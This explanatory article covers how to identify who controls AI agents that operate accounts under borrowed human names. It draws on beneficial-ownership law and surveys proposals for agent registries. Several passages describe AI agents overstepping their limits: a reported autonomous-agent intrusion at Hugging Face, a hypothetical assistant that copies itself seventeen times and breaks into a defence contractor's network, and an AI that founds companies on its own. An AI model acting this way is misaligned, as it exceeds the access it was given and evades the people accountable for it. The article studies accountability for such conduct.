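# Tracing the AI system behind an account that appears to be human

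## The name on an account and whoever, or whatever, runs it

Most online accounts carry the name of a person or an organisation, the account holder, but someone else may be using the account. Secretaries answer their employers' mail, and thieves use other people's passwords. People who deal with an account tend to assume that its holder is the one writing, buying or applying for work through it, and AI agents make that assumption less safe. An AI agent is an AI model combined with software that lets it take actions, such as posting, browsing or paying, over many steps. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an agent that compares products in a web browser and buys goods online. Such an agent can work through an account under the holder's name, much as the holder would, and the person at the other end may see no difference.

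An older form of this problem has existed in finance for decades. A company can have a director who signs whatever somebody else tells him to sign, and banks, tax offices and police have worked hard to identify the person giving the instructions. Some writers on AI agents draw openly on that work. *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) compares the task of linking an agent's acts to a human being with the "know your customer" rules, which require banks to establish who their clients are.

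### An invented freelancer

In an invented case, a woman named Joan Petrie opened an account on a freelance marketplace, a site where clients post jobs and self-employed workers bid for them, and passed its identity check with her own passport. She then answered an advertisement from a broker, who now pays her $150 a month to use her login. She has not looked at the account since.

An AI agent runs the account day and night. It reads new job posts, writes proposals, negotiates prices, delivers blog articles and product comparisons, and thanks clients for their reviews. A marketing firm called Larkmoor set it up. Petrie has never met anyone from Larkmoor and does not know the firm exists. The agent writes with a model that Larkmoor did not build. An AI company runs the model on its own servers and bills Larkmoor for each call. Larkmoor also has a customer that makes vitamin supplements, and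 these products often appear in the articles.

The chain runs from Petrie, the account holder, to the agent, then to Larkmoor, to Larkmoor's account with the AI company, and finally to the model. Larkmoor is the operator, the party that deploys an agent, sets its task and holds the account with the company that supplies its model. The AI company is the provider, which hosts the model and logs the calls made to it. A principal is a person or organisation that an agent acts for. Larkmoor and the supplement maker are both principals here, because Larkmoor keeps the fees that clients pay and the supplement maker gets the publicity.

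This chain has two accounts under different names, and nobody sees both. *Who Owns This Agent?* (Chocron, Gressel and colleagues, 2026) describes the general pattern. The provider, which the paper calls the "vendor", records the model's input and output, the time, the session and the paying account, but does not see what the agent then does. The people on the receiving end see the agent's actions but not the model calls behind them. In the invented case, the marketplace holds a scan of Petrie's passport and every message sent in her name, while the provider holds Larkmoor's billing details and the drafts of those messages. Petrie's name may also appear in the provider's logs, because the agent signs messages with it, but the provider has no reason to look for it.

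Chocron and colleagues acknowledge that the problem is partly familiar, since agents leave much the same traces as people do and human attackers are hard to identify for similar reasons. Investigators can already use platform records, payment trails and court orders to reach an operator. The researchers worry about how many such investigations will be needed once agents act at machine speed.

### Accounts that others already run

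Parts of the Petrie arrangement exist today, some lawful and some not. Upwork, a large freelance marketplace, has announced a way for customers to link their accounts to Claude, ChatGPT and other AI tools. According to its help page for Claude, the AI drafts proposals and messages and the account holder approves them, but the holder must accept offers and approve payments on Upwork's own site. ConductAtlas (2026), which tracks changes to companies' terms of service, reports that users are responsible for everything a connected agent does, that messages written by an agent must be labelled, and that users may not pass them off as human work.

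These rules fit a freelancer who uses AI and stays in charge. They assume that the person logged in is the person named on the account, but Petrie sold her login. An agent that uses her password in an ordinary web browser bypasses the official connection that would attach the label. Larkmoor, or the agent itself, then approves the payment as the "account holder".

An older, illegal form of this practice involved no AI. In February 2026 a federal court in Washington sentenced Oleksandr Didenko, a Ukrainian, to 60 months in prison. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Ukrainian National Sentenced in 'Laptop Farm' Scheme*, he ran a website where overseas IT workers, including North Koreans, could buy or rent stolen American identities and use them to win jobs on freelance platforms. He managed as many as 871 identities and paid people in Virginia, Tennessee and California to keep computers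 running in their homes. The workers appeared to clients as American freelancers, and their income went on the tax records of the people whose identities they used.

Didenko's scheme closely resembles Petrie's account, with two differences. His identities were stolen, whereas Petrie lent hers, and a human still did the work behind each of his accounts. The second difference affects scale, because a scheme like his needs a worker for every few accounts, while Larkmoor can put the same agent behind as many accounts as it likes and runs short of names instead.

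American courts have begun to consider who is acting when an AI agent works inside someone's account, though so far only where the company behind the agent is known. Amazon sued the AI company Perplexity over a shopping agent that entered customers' password-protected Amazon accounts, allegedly without identifying itself as an AI. On 4 August 2026 the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, threw out a temporary order against Perplexity. According to Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026), the judges held that the customer had "accessed" Amazon's computers and the agent had merely helped. The holding is limited to two anti-hacking statutes and leaves contract claims open. The judges also noted that the result might be different for a more autonomous agent, or one in more direct contact with the website's servers. On 18 August, Amazon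 asked the full court to rehear the case, FindLaw reported.

The court's reasoning depends on the customer having told the agent what to do, but Petrie gave it no instructions. If whoever gives the agent its task counts as the one accessing the account, then the person using Petrie's account is probably a Larkmoor employee unknown to the marketplace.

### Four questions inside one

"Who is really behind this account?" can mean at least four things. A client who has hired Petrie may want to know whether a person or an AI is acting, which model it is, who deployed it, or who benefits. People often confuse these questions, and they sometimes credit a proposal that answers one with answering the others.

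Even if the client proves that an AI wrote the articles, she won't know whether a person ran the account. Petrie could have been using AI properly, approving each draft before it went out, in which case both a person and an AI were involved. The proof also wouldn't identify the model or the company that hosts it. For example, in 2026 the AI company Hugging Face detected an intrusion by an autonomous agent, contained it and began to reconstruct what the agent had done. According to Chocron and colleagues, nothing in the attack traffic offered a standard way to identify OpenAI as the company responsible. OpenAI's responsibility became clear only when its own inquiry into odd behaviour during an evaluation was connected with Hugging Face's inquiry.

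Even if the client learns which model runs the account, perhaps from a stray error message, that doesn't identify the operator, because a popular model has many customers and any of them could be running the account. Arbel and colleagues illustrate this with a story in which a householder lets an AI assistant speed up the home internet connection. The assistant makes seventeen copies of itself and brings in models from other companies, and three months later the FBI comes to the house about intrusions into a defence contractor's network. The logs identify the culprit down to the model's build number, but this doesn't help anyone find the person who sent it. The label could also be false, since the logs record only what the agent called itself. More than one model may also be involved, because a single agent can hand parts of its work to different models.

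Finding who deployed the agent requires the provider's help or a mistake by the operator. The provider can search its logs for the session and find the account that ran it, which in the simplest case is in Larkmoor's name. Chocron and colleagues define their goal in one place as finding the account behind the model calls and in another as finding the operator. These are the same in their model because the operator holds the account. Outside the model, Larkmoor could have opened its account in the name of a junior employee or a shell company, and the search would then turn up another borrowed name instead of Larkmoor's.

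Larkmoor benefits, but so does the supplement maker, which gains from every favourable mention. The supplement maker may have ordered the mentions, or it may have bought "content marketing" and asked no questions. Identifying the deployer does not show which happened. Inferring the deployer from who benefits is no safer, since a company can profit from an agent it has never heard of.

Hadfield, Hendrycks and Wu (2026) keep most of these matters apart in their proposal for an "agent profile", a record that an agent's counterparties could consult. One part lists the models the agent uses and the company that provides the agent. Another names the principal, the legal person for whom the agent ultimately acts. A third covers what the agent may do and who authorised it. Unlike Petrie's clients, anyone consulting an agent profile already knows that the actor is an AI, so the profile has no entry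 for this.

### The company with a borrowed director

A shell company is a company with no real business of its own, often used to hold assets or accounts. Picture a property developer who wants to buy a flat without his name appearing anywhere. He has a firm set up a shell company and pays a stranger to be its director. The stranger is a nominee: someone who holds a directorship, or shares, in their own name on another's instructions. The developer is the beneficial owner, the human being who ultimately owns or controls the company, whatever name appears on paper. (What counts as control is a legal question with several tests.) Set beside Petrie's account, the parts line up roughly like this:

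| Petrie's account | The developer's company |
|---|---|
| The marketplace account | The shell company |
| Petrie, who lends her name | The nominee director |
| The agent, which does the daily work | No close match; perhaps a clerk |
| Larkmoor, which gives the agent its task | The developer, or an adviser who passes on his orders |
| The human owners of Larkmoor and of the supplement maker | The developer, as beneficial owner |
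| The marketplace and the provider | The bank and the firm that set up the company |

Larkmoor cannot be a beneficial owner, because a beneficial owner must be a human being. A bank examining the chain would ask who owns the marketing firm. The bottom row contains what regulators call intermediaries, businesses that someone must go through to act and that can therefore check who is acting.

The comparison holds best for the person whose name is used. In both cases the name is real, the paperwork is in order and the instructions come from someone or something else. Checking Petrie's passport more carefully would not reveal who instructs her, because the passport is hers. The Tax Justice Network, a campaign group that works on financial secrecy, sees little difference between using a nominee and registering a company under a false identity invented with AI. The invented identity is arguably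 easier to detect, since a good check might expose it but would not expose a real person who had agreed to lend their name.

The likeness weakens further back in the chain. A nominee director at least signs the documents, while Petrie does nothing. More seriously, the search for a beneficial owner assumes that a human at the end of the chain makes the decisions. The Tax Justice Network imagines someone who asks a freely available AI to make money, after which the AI decides on its own to set up and run companies. The person who made the request might neither own any part of those companies nor control what they do. The group proposes looking for whoever benefits as well as whoever controls, which fits Larkmoor's customer rather well. It is harder to say whether "control" means anything when no human makes the decisions.

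Agents, unlike directors, can also multiply. Hadfield and colleagues note that someone can split an agent into versions, clone it or merge it with another, and that an identification scheme would have to cover agents that last 20 milliseconds as well as those that last 20 years. Arbel and colleagues write that starting a new copy of a model is millions of times easier than stealing an identity or forming a company. Their figure is more rhetorical than measured, but copying a model is surely easier. They distinguish "thin" identification, which ties an AI's acts to a human principal, from "thick" identification, which tells one AI from another, and argue that the law will need both because agents make decisions that no human reviews. Thin identification would be enough for Petrie's clients, who want to know whom to complain to and don't mind how many copies of the agent wrote the article.

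Unlike the developer, who cannot easily do without a bank, Larkmoor could do without a provider by downloading a model and running it on its own machines. No outside company would then have any log to search. Chocron and colleagues leave such agents out of their method. They argue that even criminals usually choose hosted models, which are more capable and less trouble, and the recent attacks they cite did rely on them. But an operator with modest needs, such as writing about vitamins, may not care about having the best model.

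### Five positions

Proposals for dealing with accounts like Petrie's fall into five groups. Hadfield and colleagues would register agents so that a third party could, when needed, connect each one to a responsible legal person. Chocron and colleagues would skip registration and trace an agent after it does harm, using records that providers already keep. A third approach is to require the AI to declare itself, along the lines of a California statute against deception by bots that Arbel and colleagues cite. Others would verify people. The Tax Justice Network suggests such a test for online company registration, but concedes that AI may learn to pass it. The fifth approach is to impose no identity duty and rely on ordinary fraud and contract law when an account does harm.

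## How financial regulators identify the person who controls a company

Regulators were trying to identify people like the developer long before anyone had to trace Larkmoor. Most countries now do this in roughly the same way, based on the recommendations of the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), an intergovernmental body that sets standards against money laundering and the financing of terrorism. FATF (2012) describes its recommendations as an international standard that countries should adapt to their own circumstances. Recommendation 24 covers companies and other legal persons. FATF tightened it in March 2022, and *Guidance on Beneficial Ownership for Legal Persons* (FATF, 2023) gives the fullest account of the new version.

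FATF defines a beneficial owner as the human being who ultimately owns or controls a company, and also includes anyone on whose behalf someone conducts a transaction. "Ultimately" covers ownership through a chain of companies and control by indirect means. A company can have several beneficial owners. The part about transactions is easy to overlook, but it covers a person who has no stake in the company and no say in running it, if a particular payment is really theirs.

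### Shares, then control, then a manager's name

Suppose the developer's shell company asks a bank for an account. The law requires banks and some other firms to identify their customers and the beneficial owners behind them, a duty called customer due diligence. Under FATF's standard, the bank first looks for anyone whose shareholding, direct or through other companies, reaches a threshold that each country may set at up to 25%. If nobody reaches the threshold, or if the bank doubts that the person who does is the real owner, it looks for people who control the company by other means. If it still finds nobody, it records the name of a senior manager.

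The bank records the manager only as holding that position, not as a beneficial owner. The European Union's 2024 anti-money-laundering regulation, which applies from 10 July 2027, is stricter about this fallback. A company that cannot name a beneficial owner will have to say so, explain why, and give the details of all its senior managers. It will not be able to use difficulty in getting the information as an excuse.

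Checking ownership before control can miss the person who controls the company. If the developer puts all the shares in a friend's name, the friend passes the ownership test with 100%, and the bank asks about control only if something makes it doubt the friend. FATF's definition still covers the developer, because it includes anyone with ultimate control, whatever their shareholding. The EU regulation closes the gap on paper by requiring the search for control to run "independently of and in parallel" to the search for owners.

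Control by "other means" includes shares with extra votes, the power to appoint most of the senior management, loans that the lender can convert into voting shares, and informal control through relatives and associates. FATF says that using or enjoying a company's assets, as the developer would by living in the flat, may be grounds for further investigation if the person is also in a position to exercise control. It concedes that such cases are harder to detect and will in practice matter less in the routine collection of ownership data. This concession is significant because people who want to hide are likely to choose informal control.

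### British, European and American versions

Britain looks for "persons with significant control". The UK Government's *Statutory guidance on the meaning of “significant influence or control” over companies* (2026) gives five conditions, and meeting one is enough:

- holding more than 25% of the shares;
- holding more than 25% of the voting rights;
- having the right to appoint or remove a majority of the board;
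- exercising "significant influence or control" over the company, or having the right to;
- exercising it, or having the right to, over a trust or partnership that itself meets one of the other conditions.

"Control" here means being able to direct what the company does, and "significant influence" means being able to ensure that it generally does what one wants. A right to do either counts even if it is never used, and so does influence without any such right. One example in the guidance is a founder who has sold most of her shares but still advises the majority shareholders how to vote, and they almost always follow her advice. Another is an outsider who regularly directs or influences a significant part of the board. Both count even if they make no money from their influence.

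Some roles, such as lawyer, accountant, lender, supplier and customer, do not by themselves count as control. Even a sole director is exempt, which makes sense if the aim is to find the person behind the director. The exemption ends when someone goes materially beyond the usual limits of the role. For example, a director loses it if she also owns the company's key patents and uses them to get her way on decisions about running the business.

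The EU regulation sets its ownership threshold at 25% or more and defines control through ownership as 50% plus one of the shares or votes. Control by other means includes the power to appoint or remove most of the board, certain veto rights, and the power to decide how the company distributes its profits. Such control may also come from family relationships or nominee arrangements. For types of company with a higher risk of money laundering, the European Commission can lower the ownership threshold, normally to 15% or less.

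The original American test came in FinCEN's *Beneficial Ownership Information Reporting Requirements* (2022), a rule from the U.S. Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network. Dorsey & Whitney's *FinCEN Issues Final Regulations* (2022) quotes its definition of a beneficial owner, which covers any individual who directly or indirectly exercises "substantial control" over a company, or who owns or controls at least 25% of it. Companies had to name everyone with substantial control, whereas the older rule for banks had asked for only one such person. Someone had substantial control if they were a senior officer, could appoint or remove senior officers or most of the board, directed important decisions, or held similar power in some other way. Greenleaf Trust's *Corporate Transparency Act* (2025) criticizes the test as so broad that companies have to guess whom to report. FinCEN did narrow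 it slightly by explaining, in a passage quoted in Money Laundering Watch's *Second Post in a Two-Post Series on the CTA Implementing Regulations*, that ordinary arm's-length advice would not give a lawyer or tax adviser substantial control.

An interim rule of 26 March 2025 soon narrowed the American rule by exempting companies formed in the United States from reporting. Cadwalader's *Redline of 31 CFR Part 1010* (2025) shows the changes line by line.

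Small differences in wording change who gets reported. If four people each own exactly 25% of a company, all four are beneficial owners under the EU and American definitions. None of them qualifies under the British share test, which requires more than 25%.

### Counting shares through other companies

Ownership percentages are harder to interpret when one company owns part of another. Suppose a woman owns 60% of company X, and X owns 40% of company Y. Multiplying the two stakes gives her 24% of Y, just under a 25% threshold. But her majority in X lets her decide how X votes its shares in Y, so someone who follows control up the chain would credit her with all 40%.

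Multiplying the ownership percentages measures her economic interest, roughly the share of Y's profits she would receive if both companies paid everything out. Following the chain instead measures her voting power. Whether she appears on the register can therefore depend on which method her country uses.

In Britain, Schedule 1A to the Companies Act 2006 treats a person with a majority stake in X as indirectly holding all the shares that X holds, so the woman has 40% of Y and Y must report her. German practice has been similar. According to Deloitte Legal, it requires dominance, normally more than 50%, at each level of the structure and does not permit multiplying the stakes together. FATF lets countries decide how to count indirect stakes. The American definition covers anyone who "directly or indirectly" owns or controls 25%. It gives no formula, but she would probably be covered because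 she controls X's 40% even if she does not own it.

The EU regulation switches to multiplying the stakes along each chain and adding the results, which JD Supra's *Changes in Beneficial Ownership rules under the new EU Anti-Money Laundering Regulation* calls a significant change. Someone with 15% through one chain and 15% through another has 30% and must be named. This formula alone would miss the woman with 24%, but Article 54 of the regulation appears to include her. It applies where ownership and control sit at different levels of a structure, and it covers people who control a company with a direct ownership interest in Y, as well as people with an ownership interest in a company that controls Y.

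With a 25% threshold, the methods give these results:

| Her stake in X | X's stake in Y | Multiplying only | Following control only | EU regulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 40% | 24%, not reported | 40%, reported | Reported |
| 30% | 60% | 18%, not reported | No majority in X, not reported | Reported |
| 45% | 90% | 40.5%, reported | No majority in X, not reported | Reported |
| 40% | 50% | 20%, not reported | No majority in X, not reported | Not reported |

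The EU regulation covers the most people but is hard to apply. It still doesn't cover the woman in the last row, who owns a fifth of Y, unless she controls Y in some other way.

Owners can stay under the threshold without a chain of companies. For example, five friends can own 20% each. FATF notes that all five are beneficial owners if the threshold is 20%. If it is 25%, none of them qualifies by ownership, and the bank has to look for control by other means. It may find it, because three of the five might have agreed to vote together, giving them 60%. If there is no such agreement, the bank ends up with a manager's name. That may be correct, since a company can have no controlling owner, but the bank would also end up with a manager's name if four of the five were holding shares for the fifth. Lowering the threshold to 20% would cover these five, but six equal shareholders would each still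 be under it.

Companies can also own each other. Suppose Nina owns 20% of company P, and company Q owns the other 80%. P owns 90% of Q, and Omar owns the remaining 10%. Following the majority stakes up from P leads to Q and then back to P, without reaching a person. Nina's direct 20% stake is below the threshold.

Multiplying works here if the investigator keeps following the loop. Each trip adds 72% (80% of 90%) of the amount added before it. Nina's share of P is therefore 20% plus 14.4% plus 10.4% and so on, which adds up to 20% ÷ (1 − 0.72), or about 71%. Omar's share of P starts at 8% and ends near 29%, but it passes 25% only at the seventh term. The formula in the EU regulation has no special rule for loops, so a company that followed the loop only once would report Nina and miss Omar.

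The sum also measures only ownership. Q's directors decide how to vote Q's 80% of P, and P's directors decide who sits on Q's board. Whoever holds those board seats may run both companies with few shares or none, so the test of control by other means matters more here than the sum.

### Duties on nominees

All these calculations fail if the named shareholder is a nominee, who takes instructions from a person FATF calls the "nominator". A nominee director routinely does a director's job on the nominator's instructions. A nominee shareholder votes as the nominator instructs or collects dividends on the nominator's behalf. Signing one document for a colleague would not usually make someone a nominee, because it is not routine.

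FATF bars companies from passing off a nominee as the owner. A nominee director is never a beneficial owner, and a nominee shareholder doesn't become one by holding shares for someone else. The American rule similarly excluded nominees from its definition of a beneficial owner. A filing that names a nominee as the owner is therefore false even if the name, passport and shareholding are all genuine.

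Beyond that, countries must adopt at least one of three measures:

- **Disclosure.** Nominees tell the company that they are nominees and who instructs them. The company or the nominee passes this to a register, which publicly marks them as nominees, for instance with an asterisk.
- **Licensing.** Only licensed people, or members of a regulated profession, may act as nominees. The authorities still record who instructs them.
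- **Prohibition.** The country bans nominee arrangements and enforces the ban. FATF warns that merely having no law on nominees will usually not be enough, since people can lend their names informally anywhere.

An EU regulation requires nominees to disclose both the nominator and the nominator's own beneficial owners, which matters when the instructions come from another company. The company then reports this information to the central register and to any bank carrying out due diligence. *Strong on risks, loose on solutions* (2022), Tax Justice Network's response to FATF's draft guidance, had argued for similar disclosure. The group wanted a government authority always to hold the nominator's details and objected to a provision that fell short of this. It also proposed licensing nominee directors and allowing them only in specific cases, such as when an institutional investor has the right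 to appoint a board member.

Such cases are common and mostly harmless. FATF allows countries to exempt low-risk ones, including employee representatives on boards and banks that hold shares for clients. The other extreme is the "signature for sale", where the nominee knows nothing about the company and serves only to hide the owner. FATF describes people in financial hardship who are paid to sign for bogus companies, often without a contract. Petrie's arrangement, at $150 a month, is close to this.

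A duty to disclose works poorly on such nominees because it relies on them to tell the truth about an arrangement meant to conceal who is in control. FATF acknowledges this for informal nominees and puts more emphasis on punishing false declarations. A prosecutor can then at least use the false declaration once the truth comes out another way.

### Evidence when the paperwork is silent

That other route usually consists of ordinary business records. An investigator who doubts the name on the form can look at several things:

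- **Signing powers.** In a signature-for-sale arrangement, FATF notes, the real owner often keeps a power of attorney, a document that lets him act for the company. Some nominees also sign undated letters of resignation, so that the owner can dismiss them at will and even backdate the dismissal.
- **Bank access.** The person who can approve payments may have no title at all. Login records can show who uses the account day to day.
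- **Emails and minutes.** The British test covers people whom a board regularly consults and whose views influence its decisions. It is hard to see how anyone would prove that without the correspondence.
- **Funding.** A lender can control a company through the terms of a loan, though FATF thinks that a bank's lending alone will rarely amount to control.
- **The destination of the money.** Dividends, consultancy fees, loans that nobody repays and the use of a flat or a car may all lead back to one person.

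Any one of these signs can mislead. A bookkeeper may have full access to the bank account but no say in the company's decisions. A lawyer may email many instructions that she is only passing on. The money trail is weaker evidence than it looks, since British law does not require a controller to profit and FATF treats enjoyment of the assets as a reason to investigate further. The case becomes strong when the signs point to the same person, especially if the supposed owner can't explain the business.

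### Three sets of records

FATF's evaluations of national systems suggested that several sources of ownership information work better than one, and since 2022 it has required countries to combine them. Companies must find out who their beneficial owners are and keep the information current. Each country must also have either an ownership register (an official database of beneficial owners) held by a public authority, or another arrangement that gives investigators the information just as quickly and reliably. Countries then add any other sources needed to address the risks, including the files banks compile through due diligence.

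British companies must still investigate who controls them, but SMB's *The Department of Business and Trade issues updated guidance on the meaning* (2026) explains that they no longer have to keep their own registers of controllers. They report the information to Companies House, the national company registry. Under the EU regulation, a company must report changes to the central register within 28 days and check its information at least once a year.

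The EU regulation requires the bank to identify the beneficial owners, take reasonable measures to verify their identity, and understand the customer's ownership and control structure. The bank must also learn the purpose of the account and monitor whether the transactions fit it. If someone claims to act for the customer, the bank must confirm that this person has the authority to do so. A bank that cannot do these things must refuse the business or end it, and consider reporting its suspicions. The bank must also carry out these checks whenever it doubts that the person it is dealing with is the customer or someone authorised to act for the customer, which would fit the case of an account run with a borrowed login.

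FATF distinguishes between verifying a person's identity and verifying their status. An identity check establishes that the person exists and is who they claim to be, while a status check establishes that they are the beneficial owner and are not exercising the rights under instruction from "an undisclosed third party". Britain is currently focusing on identity checks, and Willans' *People of significant control* reports that all individuals with significant control need to verify their identity in 2026. The developer's friend could easily pass an identity check, so only a status check, which takes much more work, could catch him.

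Comparing records is one way to find entries that need checking. Suppose the register names the friend as sole owner, but the bank holds a power of attorney that lets the developer run the company's account. The bank could then file a discrepancy report with the registry. FATF recommends that countries consider using such reports to supplement verification, with safeguards. Reports should cover differences of fact and leave out spelling mistakes. Companies should learn of a mismatch in time to correct it, and the register can flag the entry as doubtful while officials resolve it.

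The method detects only inconsistent stories, so it will miss a careful developer who gives the company, the register and the bank the same false one. Later sections discuss how often registers and banks have caught such people in practice.

### The same tests on an AI-run account

Most of these tests have a fairly natural counterpart for an account like Petrie's:

| Test for a company | Question about an AI-run account |
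|---|---|
| Ownership above a threshold | Who receives the money the account earns, and how much of it? |
| Control by other means | Who sets the agent's task, and who can change it or stop the agent? |
| A right to control, used or unused | Who could take over the account tomorrow? |
| The person on whose behalf a transaction takes place | For whom did the agent write this article or make this purchase? |
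| Disclosure by nominees | Does the account holder act for someone else, and for whom? |
| Verification of status | Does the person in the passport decide what the account does? |
| The senior manager as fallback | If nobody can find a controller, which reachable person goes on file, and does the file admit that the search failed? |
| Discrepancy reports | Do the platform's records and the provider's records name the same person? |

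The money test works for Petrie but not for everyone else. If her account earned $3,000 a month, her $150 would be 5% of it, far below any threshold, and the other 95% would lead towards Larkmoor. The test would miss the supplement maker, because it gains from sales that never pass through the account. The question about transactions might identify the supplement maker's human owners if somebody asked it about a particular article.

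Larkmoor appears to control the agent, because it wrote the agent's instructions and can rewrite them. The British exemptions for ordinary business dealings would also help here. The provider is a supplier, and hosting the model would not make it a controller. The supplement maker is a customer as long as it only buys publicity, but if it sent Larkmoor a weekly list of what the agent should write, it would start to look like a controller too.

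A right that its holder never uses is harder to deal with. Petrie could probably contact the marketplace, reset her password and shut everyone else out, so under the British wording she might count as a controller of an account she never looks at. FATF's rule on nominees gives a better result, because someone who lends her name to someone else is not the owner, whatever the documents allow her to do. But that rule only helps once somebody knows that Petrie is a nominee.

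A discrepancy report might reveal it, since the marketplace and the provider hold different names. In finance, a bank can make the comparison because it can look up its customer in the register, and FATF makes this access a precondition for requiring reports. But the marketplace and the provider have no shared register.

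## The case for registering AI agents and their principals

The marketplace and the provider could compare names if both could look up who is responsible for each agent. Supporters of registration want to create that record mainly so that people have someone to sue. Hadfield (2026), in *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance*, starts with company registration. A company must register before it does business, and its entry names someone at a known address who will accept legal papers. A customer with a claim can look up the entry instead of tracking down the shareholders. An AI agent that signs contracts for days without its user's involvement has no such entry. The user may well be liable, but a supplier who contracts with the agent cannot tell who the user is.

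Hadfield sees a second advantage. The law could require everyone who deals with an agent to check its registration, as employers must check that a new employee is allowed to work. A government could then make it illegal to trade with a dangerous agent by cancelling its registration, though the agent might keep running.

Many users should also want to register. Arbel and colleagues expect suppliers to ask for registration whenever there is a delay between a promise and its performance, because suppliers will want to know that somebody can pay if the agent doesn't keep its promise.

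### A number plate that differs for each reader

Hadfield and colleagues published their design in August 2026, after a two-day workshop with 25 people from universities, AI companies, standards bodies, regulators and industry. An agent registers with a third party, the registry, which links it to a principal. The principal must be a legal person, meaning a human being or an organisation that the law treats as a person. The agent then receives an agent ID, which it can show to anyone it deals with and which the registry can trace to the principal.

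They chose a "pairwise pseudonymous identifier". They compare it to a number plate, which means little to a passer-by but can be traced to the owner through the registry's records. "Pairwise" means that an agent has a different identifier for each counterparty. This gives the principal more privacy than a plate gives a driver. Two people who see the same car can use its plate to link their sightings, but two shops that dealt with the same agent would hold unrelated identifiers.

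Login services already produce identifiers like this, often with a keyed hash, a function that scrambles its input in a way that only the holder of a secret key can reproduce. A registry could use the same method:

identifier = H(secret key, agent's registration number, counterparty's name)

An agent always shows a given shop the same string, so the shop can recognise a returning customer or refuse one that cheated it. Another shop's name produces a string with no visible connection to the first, and only the registry can link the two.

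A string alone proves little because a thief could copy it, so the register that Arbel and colleagues propose would hold a public key for each entry. The agent signs its messages with a matching private key, and the counterparty checks the signature against the register in a fraction of a second, much as a browser checks that a website is genuine. The agent would need a separate key for each shop, because using the same public key everywhere would give the shops a common label for it.

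A shop can learn from the identifier that somebody answers for the agent, but not whether the agent may spend $50,000. That information belongs in the agent profile, which records the agent's models, principal and authority. The agent files the profile with the registry in advance and can let counterparties consult it. The profile's "bill of materials" lists the models and any evaluations of them or the agent. An industry could add its own fields, such as a short description of the agent's goal.

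Counterparties can choose how much to check, if anything. A news site might ignore identity, a shop might confirm only that the identifier exists, and a bank might ask for the authorisation and the principal's name before a large transfer. Hadfield and colleagues suggest stricter requirements for opening bank accounts, renting AI chips and synthesising biological materials. A neutral third party could hold sensitive data, including the link between identifier and principal, in escrow and release it only through due legal process after the agent had caused harm. Arbel and colleagues compare a similar arrangement to a card payment, where the shop knows that the card is valid and the bank knows whose it is.

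Hadfield and colleagues think industry could start registering agents and their principals using existing and proposed standards, without a new law or public body. In her own paper, Hadfield is more doubtful about private registries, because they can govern only their members and the parties to a transaction. If an agent harmed someone outside the scheme, that person would need a public register.

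### One purchase by a registered agent

Suppose Tom Ashby's greeting-card company uses an AI agent to commission twelve drawings of garden birds. The company registers the agent and proves its own identity to the registry. The agent's profile lists its model and includes a permission, signed by Ashby, to commission artwork for up to $3,000 an order until the end of the year. The company's name goes into escrow.

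In the system that Arbel and colleagues describe, the holder of the main key can grant narrower powers through delegation credentials, which are signed digital permissions limited by time, money or type of action. For example, an agent might start a second agent to look through portfolios and give it a credential that covers only viewing pictures. If the second agent tries to place an order, the check fails. Each action carries the signature of the credential behind it, so an investigator can follow the chain back to the main key.

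The agent chooses an illustrator, Lena Voss, and offers her $2,400, with $600 of it in advance. Voss's marketplace checks the registry, which confirms that the identifier is valid and that the agent may commit $2,400. Voss does not learn who her customer is. She delivers the drawings, and the agent takes the files and stops replying.

Voss is owed $1,800. With the register, she has an identifier and a signed order, rather than just an abandoned conversation and perhaps a payment reference. If the name held in escrow can be released only through legal process, she must sue the unnamed holder of the identifier and ask a court to order the release, which is a lot of trouble for $1,800. A registry could make this easier by forwarding court papers to the principal, as a company's registered representative does. Voss might then need the name only if Ashby's company ignored the papers.

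Disclosure gives Voss someone to sue, but she still has to prove her case. *When AI Agents Transact, What Happens Next?*, from the American arbitration body AAA-ICDR, lists the questions that can arise when nobody can explain a deal: what the agent agreed to, on whose authority, under what terms and in which jurisdiction. The profile helps with the question of authority, since Ashby can hardly deny that he allowed the agent to spend this much. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) proposes a much larger register of AI systems and data, and counts this as one of its main benefits, because the register would record an agent's limits before anything goes wrong. The paper adds that the record helps mainly in disputes between the principal and those who dealt with the agent. How it would affect claims by outsiders remains open.

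The trail can also mislead. If a thief had stolen the agent's private key, the trail would still lead to Ashby. And because a shell company is a legal person, the name in escrow might belong to one with no money and a nominee director. Voss would then face the same problem as the bank that dealt with the property developer.

### Proposals, drafts and the little law there is

The idea took shape when agents could do far less. *IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) proposed identifying each "instance" of an AI system, roughly one user's chat session, and attaching information such as past incidents and links to the instances that had created it. In one example, a user sets up an agent to make scam phone calls, and the agent starts helpers at several AI companies. The police follow the links from the helpers to the first agent and then to the user. The paper acknowledged that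 internet providers' records might lead to the same person, in which case IDs would mainly save time. It recommended only limited experiments, in which agents without IDs could still use services.

Later designs differ in what a register is for. *Agent Identity Registry System* (Drake, 2026) describes a single worldwide database with competing registrars, partly modelled on the internet's domain name system. At its two highest levels of assurance, each identity needs its own physical security device, which would make it expensive to register swarms of agents at those levels, though a lower level admits agents with software alone. But the design aims to recognise the same agent over time, and human operators are "accommodated but not required". Nobody has the authority to revoke an identity, which rules out the kind of off-switch Hadfield wants.

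*Who is the 'I' in AI?* (Ramil, Al Kafi and colleagues, 2026) requires an accountable human. Its scheme has four layers: a fingerprint of the AI model, a fingerprint of its behaviour, a cryptographic identity, and a delegation from the human. The behavioural layer should catch an owner who registers one model and then runs another. *AICID* (2026) proposes a much narrower register, for AI systems that write scientific papers. Anyone registering such a system must log in with an ORCID, an identifier for individual human researchers, so that fabricated data could be traced to a named person.

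None of these designs is a standard. Drake's text is an Internet-Draft, a working document that anyone can submit to the Internet Engineering Task Force, which sets many of the internet's technical standards. The task force has not endorsed it, and it expires on 30 April 2027.

Official American work is also at an early stage. In February 2026 the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) released a draft paper for comment, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and Artificial Intelligence Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), which proposed a project to demonstrate how identity standards could apply to agents. NIST was still discussing design principles in October, when it published *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026). The intelligence official Doug Cossa said in August that the government had no unified system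 across its agencies for establishing the identity of AI agents, according to PYMNTS's *US Intelligence Chief Calls for Digital IDs for AI Agents* (2026).

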